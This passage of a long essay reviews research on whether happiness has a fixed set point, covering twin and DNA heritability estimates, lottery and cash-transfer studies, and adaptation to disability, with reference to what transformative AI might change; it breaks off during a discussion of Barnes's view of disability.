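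Counting only the variants that researchers have identified understates what DNA contributes. Researchers can also test whether unrelated people who are more alike across the whole genome are more alike in well-being. Bartels describes a study of about 11,500 Swedish and Dutch people that used this method. Common variants together accounted for 5–10% of the variance in answers to a single question, and for 12–18% after a correction for measurement error. For personality, where the samples are now larger, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, published in September 2026, identifies 1,260 variants and estimates that common variants explain 4.8–9.3% of the variance in each trait.

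These figures are well below the twin estimates of 32–40%. Bartels attributes much of the gap to gene combinations, which this method does not detect. Rare variants probably also contribute, and twin studies may overstate heritability if identical twins' environments are more alike than fraternal twins'. The DNA evidence can't yet settle how much each explanation matters, but it makes it hard to believe that genes have no influence. In *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates*, comparisons within families, which rule out most differences in upbringing, gave little sign that the environment had produced the genetic associations with personality. *Shared genetic architectures of subjective well-being* (2022) covers 110,919 Koreans and 563,176 people of European ancestry and finds that genetic predictions of well-being carry over between the two populations.

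Those predictions are polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect. At present they predict almost nothing about how happy someone is. *Building machine learning prediction models for well-being*, a Dutch study of adults from a twin register, tested them on people whose data had not been used to build the model. The genetic scores explained none of the variance and were, if anything, slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. Neighbourhood characteristics explained about 5%, and psychological and social factors such as optimism, personality and social support explained 70%.

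Optimism and personality are themselves partly heritable, and optimism overlaps with reported happiness, so the 70% does not measure how much the environment matters. But the failure of the genetic scores does show that nobody can currently predict a person's set point from their DNA. Because hundreds of variants explain about 1% of the variation, gene editing to raise the set point would also have few useful targets.

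### Why heritability does not cap the average

Average height rose over the twentieth century even though height is highly heritable. Similarly, Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Worldwide Well-Being* that intelligence test scores rose a great deal from one generation to the next, although adult intelligence is substantially heritable.

The reason is visible in the definition. Write a person's happiness as

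h = μ + G + N

where μ is the average for the population, G is how far the person's genes put them above or below that average, and N is how far everything else does. Heritability is the variance of G divided by the combined variance of G and N. The average, μ, does not appear in it. Whatever benefits everybody equally changes μ and leaves heritability exactly where it was, and a twin study cannot detect it, because both twins in every pair have it.

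If happiness has a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and a heritability of 0.36, its variance is 4, of which genes account for 0.36 × 4 = 1.44 and everything else for 2.56. The square roots of these give standard deviations of 1.2 points for genes and 1.6 points for everything else, which don't sum to 2 because only variances add. So a person whose genes are one standard deviation better than average for happiness can expect to be 1.2 points happier than average, and a person who is one standard deviation better than average in everything else can expect to be 1.6 points happier.

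The standard deviation of 1.6 points overstates the environment's influence because it includes measurement error. Røysamb and colleagues put the reliability of well-being measures at around 0.80, which would make 0.8 of the total variance of 4 measurement error. Subtracting that from the non-genetic variance of 2.56 leaves 1.76 for real non-genetic influences, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Much of this influence is temporary. If genes account for 80% of the stable variance, as Lykken and Tellegen estimated, and all of the genetic influence is stable, then the stable variance is 1.44/0.8 = 1.8. Only 0.36 of that is non-genetic, which is a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

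The strongest case for pessimism that twin studies can supply is roughly that, within the societies studied, differences in people's circumstances seem to leave fairly small lasting differences in their happiness. This is a reason to doubt that moving an already comfortable person into a more fortunate position in the same society would make them much happier in the long run. It does not show what would happen if conditions changed for the whole society, because twin studies measure only differences around that society's average.

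The table applies the same arithmetic to three imaginary changes, starting from an average of 6.

| Illustration | Average | Genetic SD | Non-genetic SD | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Everyone gains one point | 7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Everyone gains one point, and half the non-genetic variance disappears | 7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Everyone loses one point, and half the non-genetic variance disappears | 5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 53% |

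Heritability is the same in the last two rows, although one population is two points happier than the other. If an AI gave everybody equally good medical care and housing, heritability might well rise, and anyone who took the new figure as a measure of how fixed happiness is would wrongly conclude that the improvement was impossible.

A pessimist who infers a cap on average happiness from heritability has to assume that people return to their old level after a general improvement, which comparing twins at one moment does not test. The simple formula also assumes that everyone gains equally from an improvement, but genes might influence who benefits, so that some people gain a lot from abundance and others very little. Bartels found only three studies that had tested whether the influence of genes on well-being depends on circumstances.

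Identical twins can also differ greatly in happiness. Bartels and colleagues looked at 624 identical Dutch pairs and found 16 in which the twins' life satisfaction differed by more than three standard deviations. On a scale from 5 to 35, the happier twins in these pairs averaged about 31 and the less happy twins about 11. These are the most extreme of hundreds of pairs, and some of the unhappy twins may only have been having a terrible year, so the gaps don't show how much identical twins typically differ. They do rule out the idea that genes keep each person's happiness within a narrow range whatever happens.

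### Simulating twins from the whole world

Twin studies within a single society cannot detect the effects of conditions that everyone there shares. One way to detect them is to study twins from many societies together. No such data exist for the whole world, so Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues simulated them. They took the average and spread of life evaluations in 157 countries from the Gallup World Poll, in which national averages run from about 2.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. For each country they generated 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal pairs, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.19, so that within every country heritability was about 38% and the shared environment explained none of the variation. Then they pooled all the pairs, computed the correlations again and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

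In the pooled data, the correlations rose to 0.50 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Finnish twins are alike partly because both live in Finland, and this similarity raises the correlation once the sample also includes Afghan twins. The correlation for fraternal twins was now more than half that for identical twins, so the formula attributed 19% of the variance to the shared environment and only 31% to genes. The researchers also tried other assumptions.

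| Simulation | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each country, as assumed at the start | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Worldwide, same number of twins per country | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Worldwide, countries weighted by population | 32% | 16% | 52% |
| Worldwide, with regional differences inside countries | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Worldwide, starting from 32% heritability for life satisfaction | 27% | 16% | 57% |
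| Worldwide, weighted by population and corrected for measurement error | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The researchers acknowledge that direct calculation gives figures similar to the simulation's, and the simulation adds no new facts about twins. If 19% of the world's variance lies between countries, the other 81% lies within them, and 38% of 81% is 31%. The simulation is useful because it quantifies how far heritability falls when living conditions vary more. It also shows that when ordinary twin studies find no effect of shared environment, the result depends on sampling one fairly uniform country at a time.

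Nearly all the twin studies behind the 38% come from Western countries, and heritability in poor countries could be quite different. The calculation also assumes that differences between countries are environmental, but a pooled twin study would count inherited differences between populations as shared environment too. Røysamb and colleagues defend this assumption by citing studies in which immigrants end up about as happy as the people of their new country. If that is right, it is encouraging for adults as well as children, because the migrants' well-being changed after they had grown up elsewhere.

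The cause is less clear. The researchers suggest several possibilities, including trust, health care, the economy, corruption and war, but their method cannot separate them. Transformative AI might provide the health care and economic growth of a happy country without providing its trust or honest government.

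## Lottery wins and cash grants

Lotteries and randomised cash grants can show whether people who get richer stay happier, because chance decides who gets the money and researchers can go back to the recipients years later. Twin studies cannot show this because they compare people at one moment.

### The Illinois winners and the accident victims

The best-known lottery study is also the smallest. Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea behind the hedonic treadmill in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They expected a lottery win to do little for happiness, because ordinary pleasures would seem dull beside the thrill of winning and winners would get used to the new pleasures the money bought.

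One study compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, found in phone books, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. In 2011 prices, the winnings averaged about $1.2 million and the smallest was $123,000, though Replication Index describes them as modest.

*How happy is a paraplegic* (Collins, 2018) reproduces each group's average happiness on a scale that goes up to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also took significantly less pleasure than the controls in everyday events, as the researchers had predicted.

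The study was too small to show that the winners had adapted completely, though many readers concluded this because the gap between winners and controls could have been due to chance. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, converted the study's results to standard deviations, and their figures imply that the winners were about 0.17 SD happier than the controls. With only 22 people in each group, chance could easily shift that gap by 0.6 SD either way, so the data fit anything from winners being 0.4 SD less happy than controls to 0.75 SD happier. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.17 SD would take more than 500 winners and as many controls.

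The researchers also questioned the winners and controls only once, so nobody knows how happy either group was before the draw. People who buy lottery tickets may also differ from the controls, who were picked from the phone book.

The accident victims were still less happy than the controls, by an average of 0.86 points, which is nearly five times the gap between the controls and the winners. If the standard deviation was about 1.1 points, as the Swedish conversion implies, the victims were about 0.8 SD below the controls. The study is therefore compatible with a fortune raising happiness almost as much as paralysis lowers it.

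The opposite claim spread widely. Replication Index traces it partly to an influential 1984 review by Ed Diener, which stated that "Lottery winners are no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than normal controls". In a 2004 TED talk that millions have watched, the psychologist Dan Gilbert said that winners and paraplegics were equally happy a year later. He has since admitted, in Behavioral Scientist's *TED All-Stars*, that he got the study wrong.

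In the longer correction that Collins quotes, Gilbert calls the study's findings weak and inconclusive. He still says that the victims were only slightly less happy, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.8 SD. He also says that better studies have since confirmed the power of adaptation, but the better studies of lottery winners do not confirm full adaptation.

### The Swedish lottery study

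In 2016, Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. The 3,362 respondents had won a total of $277 million after tax, in 2011 prices.

The study is convincing because, within each group of players it compared, the amounts won differed only by chance. Some of the players subscribed to a monthly lottery called Kombi. The researchers matched each large winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets in the month of the win. The other players had bought scratch cards and won a place on a television show, where a further draw set the size of the prize. The researchers compared these players only with others who had won the same type of prize, in the same year and under the same rules.

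The researchers also wrote down their analysis plan before they saw the data. Their letter to the players did not mention lotteries, so that winners would not answer with their win in mind. About 69% of the people they approached responded, and big winners were as likely to respond as small ones.

Each $100,000 in lottery winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.027. The effects on happiness (0.016 SD) and mental health (0.013 SD) were not distinguishable from zero. These figures come from the working paper. The final article, by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) under the same title, reports the same pattern.

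An effect of 0.037 SD per $100,000 is small. It equals 0.07 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10, so a $400,000 prize would move a player from the average of 7.2 to about 7.5. But there was no sign that the effect faded. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect per $100,000 was 0.058 SD on life satisfaction and 0.038 SD on happiness, though the happiness result fell just short of statistical significance. Satisfaction with personal finances did decline with the years since the win, possibly in part because winners were gradually spending the money.

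The lack of fading has two qualifications. The year in which someone won was not random, so early winners may differ from late ones. And nobody answered the survey within five years of winning, so the researchers could not see any earlier adaptation. They measured the remaining gain but not its initial size, so in the model of aspirations they could show that κ, the share of the gain that people get used to, is less than 1, but could not estimate it.

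To compare the prizes with income, the researchers converted each one into the yearly payment it could fund for 20 years. A prize of $100,000 becomes about $6,000 a year. By this measure, raising the natural logarithm of household income by one unit raises life satisfaction by 0.377 SD and happiness by 0.165 SD. Doubling a household's income would therefore raise its members' life satisfaction by about half a point out of 10 and their happiness by about 0.2 points. The happiness estimate is uncertain because the true effect could be zero. Both estimates also depend on the 20-year assumption. If winners spread the money over 30 years, it added less to their yearly income, so the effect of each unit of income was larger.

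In the model, one unit of log income has a lasting effect of β(1 − κ). In the Swedish results, this effect is about 0.7 points for life satisfaction and 0.3 points for happiness. The illustration of three-quarters adaptation used 0.25, which is too low for life satisfaction but about right for happiness.

Players' answers about happiness and life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.86, but the researchers could reject the hypothesis that money affects both equally. In a summary by the Swedish Institute for Social Research, Lindqvist suggests that people answer the happiness question according to how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction depends more on whether they have what they think they can demand of life. The mental health questions, which asked about feelings over the past two weeks, support that interpretation. The Swedish results therefore favour the pessimistic argument only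 if welfare consists of good moods.

Much of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from winners' greater satisfaction with their finances. When the researchers held satisfaction with personal finances constant, the effect of the prize on life satisfaction fell by 73%. They also asked about seven other parts of life, including health, friends, home and neighbourhood, and found no clear effect on any of them except a marginal one on spare time. Winners put much of the money into safe investments, worked slightly less and spent the rest slowly.

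### Why earlier lottery studies disagreed

Before the Swedish study, some lottery studies found very large benefits and others found none. Most of this disagreement came from small prizes. The table shows some of the earlier results, which Lindqvist and colleagues put on the same scale as their own.

| Study | Winners | Average prize | Outcome | Effect of $100,000 (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
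| Brickman and colleagues, 1978 | 22 | $1,182,000 | Happiness | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Mikael Lindahl, 2005 | 626 | $5,600 | Mental health | 0.280 | 0.124 |
| Peter Kuhn and colleagues, 2011 | 223 | $22,500 | Happiness after six months | −0.112 | 0.216 |
| Benedicte Apouey and Andrew Clark, 2015 | 674 | $5,800 | Life satisfaction after two years | 1.369 | 0.424 |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 2,589 | $106,000 | Life satisfaction after 5–22 years | 0.037 | 0.014 |

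Apouey and Clark's estimate, taken literally, means that winning $100,000 raises life satisfaction by more than the gap between an average person and someone in the top tenth. Their winners had won $5,800 on average. If the Swedish estimate is right, a prize of that size raises life satisfaction by about 0.002 SD, too little for a survey of a few hundred winners to detect.

A study with such low statistical power will usually find no significant effect. When it does find one, the estimate is almost certain to be too big, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. Apouey and Clark's estimate had to be at least 0.83 SD per $100,000 to do so, more than twenty times the Swedish figure. For the earlier studies that reported significant effects on mental health, Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that the chance of detecting a realistic effect was at most 7%. They add that significant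 results from such studies would overstate the effect at least fivefold and would have the wrong sign between 15% and 45% of the time.

The researchers considered whether small prizes do more good per dollar and whether the effects are larger soon after a win, since either could explain the gap. Leaving out their largest prizes raised the estimates for two of the four outcomes, but not nearly enough to close it. The earlier studies also don't show larger effects soon after a win. Kuhn and colleagues found a slightly negative effect after six months, and Apouey and Clark found larger effects after two years than after one. Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, also found benefits in German panel data, where winners became more satisfied with their income.

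Brickman's famous estimate for happiness is close to the Swedish one, at 0.014 against 0.016. The match is partly luck, since his winners had far larger prizes and the conversion assumes that every dollar has the same effect. But the two studies do not contradict each other, and both are compatible with a small lasting gain in happiness.

### Monthly cash in rich countries

Lottery studies mostly cover people who weren't poor, while cash trials usually recruit people on low incomes, who should have more to gain. The trials also follow the same people from before the payments start, which makes it much easier to see whether any gain in happiness fades.

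The largest American trial of cash grants gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income adults from November 2020 to October 2023, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health*, report large improvements in stress and psychological distress in the first year and none afterwards. Over all three years, they could rule out an average gain in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations. Vivalt, Rhodes and Bartik, who studied employment in the same trial, found that subjective well-being was also higher in the first year and then fell back to the level of the control group.

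This looks like the hedonic treadmill, and it is the best evidence for it from any study of money. But by the end of the trial, the recipients also no longer reported being better able to meet their food needs than the control group. Getting used to having enough food would not by itself make someone report having too little. In this respect the recipients' circumstances had stopped being better, so adaptation can't be the whole explanation for the fading. The trial also began in the middle of the pandemic, when money may have been unusually useful, which could explain part of the early gain.

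Eva, a researcher on the trial, accepts in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* that the money produced no lasting gains in life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular parts of life, or the balance of good and bad feelings. Eva still thinks the money may have improved people's lives in ways the surveys missed. It gave people more choices, and none of them turned it down.

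A German trial found almost the opposite. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years, from spring 2021, with 1,580 who received only small fees for completing surveys. All of them were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had below-average incomes when the trial began. Over the three years, recipients' life satisfaction was 0.426 SD higher than the control group's, on a measure combining overall satisfaction with satisfaction in several parts of life. Their mental health was 0.306 SD better, and their sense of purpose was 0.250 SD stronger. None of these gains faded during the trial.

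For the March 2026 update, the researchers followed all participants for 18 months after the last payment. Recipients scored 0.379 SD higher on the overall index of mental health and well-being during the trial, and 0.362 SD higher at the end of the follow-up.

Satisfaction with income followed a different pattern. Recipients were 0.68 SD more satisfied than the control group after six months but only 0.35 SD more satisfied after three years, and the difference mostly vanished once the payments stopped. Bohmann and colleagues think that people got used to the money itself but kept benefiting from what they did with it. Recipients slept longer, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and felt more in control of their lives. They also saved about a third of the payments, or roughly €14,000 each. They therefore still had some of the money when the payments ended, and 18 months may be too soon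 to tell what happens when it runs out.

The German effects are surprisingly large. The payments raised the average recipient's income by about 60%, which at the Swedish rate should raise life satisfaction by about 0.18 SD. The trial found 0.351 SD on a similar question about life as a whole. Part of the gap may reflect disappointment among people who had applied and received nothing, because the control group's satisfaction fell slightly during the trial. The researchers argue that disappointment does not drive their results, and without that fall the gain is still 0.275 SD. The trial also chose its participants from more than two million volunteers, and people keen to receive a basic income may have had good plans for the money.

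The researchers asked about overall life satisfaction before the payments began, but not again until a year into the trial. If it spiked in the first few months and then fell back, as the American results might suggest, they would have missed the spike. But they did measure stress at six months, and the benefit was no larger at that point than later.

The difference between the two trials is too large to be chance, and nobody has tested what explains it. Bohmann and colleagues note that the American households had three members on average, so each person's share of the money was smaller and the recipient may not have had full say over it. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. If money simply mattered most to the poor, we would expect a larger effect in the American trial, because its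 participants were poorer.

Another difference is that the American recipients worked moderately less, while the German study found no fall in the share of recipients in the labour force. The German researchers think that keeping a job helped, since it provides structure and company as well as pay.

Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that monthly payments resist adaptation better than lump sums do. The Swedish data don't support this. Lindqvist and colleagues studied winners of both kinds and found clear gains only among those who received a lump sum. This was one of 20 comparisons, so the difference may well be due to chance, but the result at least shows that regular payments aren't necessary for a lasting gain.

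A smaller American trial supports the German one. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) describes a trial in Stockton, California, that gave 131 people $500 a month for two years and compared them with 200 others. Recipients reported less mental distress and better energy than the control group. Bohmann and colleagues nevertheless cite this trial among those suggesting that cash does not improve well-being in rich countries, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the outcome and period one chooses.

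### Cash and houses in poor countries

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies of nearly 117,000 people in poor countries, with an average follow-up of two years, and found a small average gain in subjective well-being and mental health. Romero et al. (2021), citing an earlier draft, put the gain at 0.100 SD. The effects were larger when the transfers were larger, whether in absolute terms or relative to recipients' previous income.

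In a separate analysis that also covered richer countries and asset transfers, Romero et al. found an average gain of 0.115 SD in low- and middle-income countries and 0.067 SD in high-income ones. The difference fits Cummins's theory that hardship pushes people below their normal range, so the poor have more to gain than the comfortable. But the support is weak, because part of the difference arises from poorer countries having more of the most effective kinds of programme, such as unconditional cash transfers.

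These studies provide little evidence on how long the gains last. Lindqvist and colleagues note that unconditional grants improved well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, though not in Ecuador. In their 2021 working paper, McGuire and colleagues called for more research on effects after five years or more. Two years is long enough to rule out a return to people's old level of well-being within months, but the gains could still disappear over a decade.

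The clearest case of fading gains in poor countries comes from an experiment, described by Replication Index, that gave prefabricated houses to randomly chosen families living in cardboard and tin shacks in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The families became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose at first, but it had returned to its starting level after about 28 months.

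The families remained satisfied with their houses, but their overall judgement of life returned to its earlier level. The German recipients, by contrast, got used to the income but remained more satisfied with their lives. Replication Index suggests that people rarely think about their house when asked about life as a whole. On that view, the families' lives had improved, but the question was too general to detect this. A defender of the treadmill would reply that people stop thinking about their house because they have adapted to it. The experiment can't settle this, but it shows that better housing doesn't automatically lead people to rate their lives more highly.

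### When everyone else gets richer too

A lottery or a cash trial makes a few people richer and leaves everyone else's income where it was. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that a prize therefore raises both a winner's absolute wealth and their wealth compared with other people's, and that their data can't separate the two. Suppose that, once people have adapted,

change in life satisfaction = a × (change in own log income) − b × (change in other people's log income)

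where *a* is the effect of one's own income and *b* is the effect of comparison with others. Lottery winners show what *a* is, because the second term is zero for them. The Swedish data put it at about 0.7 points. If everybody's income doubled, each person would gain (a − b) × 0.69 points, and the lotteries reveal nothing about *b*. If *b* is zero, the gain is about half a point for everyone. If *b* is as large as *a*, there is no gain at all, and a society could grow rich without becoming more satisfied, even though each lottery winner in it does become more satisfied.

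The cash studies in poor countries offer a little evidence about *b*. If comparison mattered a lot, people who saw their neighbours receive money should have become less happy. McGuire and colleagues found that this happened in two studies, but the average effect on people who received nothing was close to zero, which is mildly encouraging. However, these people may also have gained when recipients spent money in local shops, which would hide any envy.

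Some of what money buys also depends on other people being poorer. A lottery winner can hire a cleaner or move to a quieter street. If everyone could afford the quiet street, its price would rise, though cleaning machines would not be scarce in the same way. Lotteries cannot show what losing money does, since every prize is a gain. Lindqvist and colleagues point to studies in which debt and falling wealth seriously harmed well-being, which matters if AI makes most people richer but takes away some people's incomes.

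## Disability, injury and illness

Studies of disability test whether people get used to bad fortune, as lottery studies do for good fortune. They also bear on one of the likelier benefits of transformative AI, better medicine. If people adapted completely to losing the use of their legs, a treatment that let them walk again would bring no lasting gain in happiness, because their happiness would have recovered without it. If they adapt only in part, a cure can restore the rest of the happiness they lost.

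National panels interview the same people year after year, so they record how happy some people were before they became disabled, which the 1978 study of accident victims did not.

### Two readings of the same panels

In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas analyzed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one who had acquired a long-term disability. The German data covered about seven years on either side of the onset, and the British data covered about three and a half years before it and five after. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 SD and then hardly recovered. A 2023 review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, adds that in Germany the fall was very small for mild disabilities and large for moderate and severe ones. Lost jobs and income explained little of the fall, since disabled people were still 0.50 SD below their starting level after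 Lucas controlled for both.

Replication Index objects that many of these people were old, and that their disability may have been one stage in a decline ending in death. Someone whose life satisfaction stays level while their health keeps worsening may be continually adapting.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, reached a different conclusion from the same British panel. They counted people as disabled if they reported being too sick or disabled to work, and as severely disabled if they also could not do at least one of four things: housework, climbing stairs, dressing, or walking for ten minutes. Life satisfaction ran from 1 to 7. Among 61 people who became disabled and stayed disabled, it fell from about 4.8 to 3.7 and had risen to 4.1 two years later. With so few people, that rise could be chance, so the main evidence is a regression on about 64,000 yearly answers:

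life satisfaction = α₀ + α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P) + other factors

D is 1 if the person is disabled now and 0 if not, and P is the share of the past three years spent disabled. The effect of a new disability is α₁, and the effect after three years of disability is α₁ + α₂ + α₃. For someone who was disabled for three years but has recovered, the effect is α₂. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated these coefficients in two ways and got opposite results.

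| Method and severity | Loss when newly disabled | Loss after three years | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | None |
| Random effects, severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | None |
| Fixed effects, moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | About 50% |
| Fixed effects, severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | About 30% |

A fixed-effects model compares each person only with themselves in other years. A random-effects model also uses differences between people, and it assumes that a person's usual satisfaction is unrelated to whether they are disabled. That assumption fails here because the 61 people already averaged 4.8 two years before their disability, while people who never reported a disability averaged 5.3.

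A made-up example shows how this can hide adaptation. Suppose disability lowers everyone's life rating by one point at first but by only half a point after three years. People with brief disabilities would rate their lives at 5 without the disability, so they report 4 when newly disabled. People with lasting disabilities had harder lives to begin with and would rate theirs at 4.5, so after three years they also report 4. A comparison of the two groups shows no adaptation, although everyone in the lasting group has regained half a point.

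Fixed effects are therefore the better choice for this question, and Oswald and Powdthavee think most of the disagreement arises because Lucas's method is closer to random effects. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they also found adaptation when they fitted a multilevel model, the type Lucas used, to 248 Germans. They say they can't be certain why the results differ.

Their estimate of 30% to 50% also depends on the sample. Among people who had answered in every year, the share recovered was about 64% for severe disability and 90% for moderate disability. In the model of aspirations, κ is the share of a change that people get used to, so these results put it between about 0.3 and 0.9. Some of the recovery may not be adaptation. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* raises the question of whether someone who gets better at using a wheelchair has adapted to their disability or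 learnt a new skill. If they have learnt a skill, their circumstances have improved, and the model would wrongly count that improvement as adaptation.

### Severity and areas of life

Later studies mostly find some recovery, though less when the condition is severe. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 people in a British survey who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and self-rated health dropped sharply, then partly recovered, with life satisfaction recovering more. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, used fixed effects on German men aged 21 to 58 and found that their life satisfaction returned over time towards its earlier level. The data came from the same panel in which Lucas had found almost no recovery.

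Two studies of older Europeans also use the same survey but reach different conclusions. De Hond, Bakx and Versteegh, in *Can time heal all wounds?*, studied about 5,000 people who developed trouble with tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money, and found that their life satisfaction returned to its earlier level. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, studied more than 3,500 people who developed trouble with basic daily activities, and found much less adaptation when the trouble persisted. The most likely reason is severity, since someone who can no longer dress or wash without help has usually lost more than someone who can no longer manage money.

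Diagnosis alone does less harm. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development* (Stacherl and Sauzet, 2023) followed 3,847 Germans who developed cancer, heart disease, diabetes or a stroke. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 10, then rose by about 0.03 a year. The researchers call this little recovery, though at that rate people would recover fully in about seven years. Participants answered only about five yearly surveys each after diagnosis, so nobody knows whether the rise continued.

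How well people recover also depends on temperament. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) tracked 307 people who became disabled and found that, after four years, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 SD more satisfied with life than moderately disagreeable ones. Set-point theorists could cite this as support, since temperament here affects how fully people recover as well as how satisfied they were to begin with.

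After disability, satisfaction recovers in some areas of life but not others. *What Happens to People After Moderate and Serious Disability?* (Powdthavee, 2008) found that severe disability reduced satisfaction with health most, followed by income and then social life, with little sign of recovery in any of them. Moderately disabled people recovered completely in every area. *Longitudinal Analysis of the Domains of Satisfaction Before and After Disability* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) found that in Germany, satisfaction with leisure recovered within three years and satisfaction with income and housing within five, while satisfaction with health stayed lower.

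The older Europeans whose life satisfaction returned to normal kept rating their health as worse. Like the families who received prefabricated houses, they still noticed the change when researchers asked about it directly. A recovery in life satisfaction therefore doesn't show that people have stopped minding the change.

### People born with a disability

People who are born with a disability often report being more satisfied with life than people who acquire one. Hiller cites a 1992 survey in which the first group averaged 5.30 and the second 4.97. Bogart (2014), in *The Role of Disability Self-Concept in Adaptation to Congenital or Acquired Disability*, found the same for disabilities that affect movement. Whether people had been born with the disability mattered, but the number of years they had lived with it did not. Replication Index points out that simple adaptation would predict the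 reverse, since someone paralysed thirty years ago has had plenty of time to get used to it.

Replication Index's explanation is that people judge their lives against ideals. A woman who has never walked forms ideals that already take this into account. A man who loses the use of his legs at forty has to revise ideals he formed while he could walk, and he may never fully do so. *Born that way or became that way* (Bogart, Rosa and Slepian, 2019) found more stigma towards disabilities people are born with than towards acquired ones, so kinder treatment of people born with disabilities doesn't seem to be the reason.

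This evidence compares different people at one moment, so other differences between the groups could explain some of it. It is also not unanimous. *Life Satisfaction and Psychological Capital in Athletes with Physical Disabilities* found that athletes born with their disability rated their lives higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If the pattern is real, it suggests that people accept the conditions they grow up with more fully than they adapt to later changes. That supports Agar's claim about the starship crew. It also weakens the hope that children who grow up amid abundance would settle at a higher baseline than their parents, because their ideals might rise to match their circumstances.

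### The disability paradox

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named the disability paradox in 1999. They interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, a British study, reports that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, far more than most outsiders would guess.

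Larger surveys support both sides of the paradox. Outsiders are right that disabled people are less satisfied with their lives on average, but wrong to imagine that most are miserable. CDC's *QuickStats* (2023) reports that about 82% of American adults with disabilities were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives in 2022, compared with 97% of adults without disabilities, after adjusting for age. The share who were dissatisfied was about six times as high among disabled adults (18% against 3%).

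One explanation of the paradox is that outsiders misjudge life with a disability. When they imagine losing their sight, they think about what they could no longer see and forget that they would still have friends, food, music and work. Another explanation is that disabled people adjust by changing their goals or finding other things to value. Both can be true, but Albrecht and Devlieger could not show adjustment from their interviews because they did not follow people over time.

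People's forecasts about themselves provide better evidence that adjustment is real. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2015) compared the life satisfaction people expected in five years with what they later reported. People who had already experienced disability, unemployment, widowhood or marriage still made systematic mistakes, partly because they did not foresee how far they would adapt. Outsiders' ignorance of disability can't explain these mistakes. People may also change how they use the scale, but *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on patients with severe brain injuries, reports evidence that this is not the main cause of the paradox.

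Other researchers doubt that there is much of a paradox. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* describes the critic Koch's argument that social support, money and ways of coping could account for the high ratings. Research on spinal cord injuries fits this argument. Replication Index reports that people paralysed from the neck down are about as satisfied as people paralysed from the waist down, and that having enough money and feeling healthy are the best predictors of satisfaction.

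*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS, some with feeding tubes, questions what people's ratings of their lives mean. When asked about the quality of their lives, the patients described the good things they still had and treated their disabilities as facts of life. They did not weigh the good against the bad, as Albrecht and Devlieger thought people do, or compare their lives with the time before they fell ill. If this way of answering is common, a high rating shows that a life contains good things but little about what the illness took away.

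### Is disability bad in itself?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes a body unusual but does not by itself make a person worse off. On this view, disabled people may well have harder lives in a society that excludes them, but full accommodation would remove the disadvantage. Part of the argument, as Hiller reconstructs it, is that everyone lacks infinitely many useful abilities, so lacking one more need not make a life worse.

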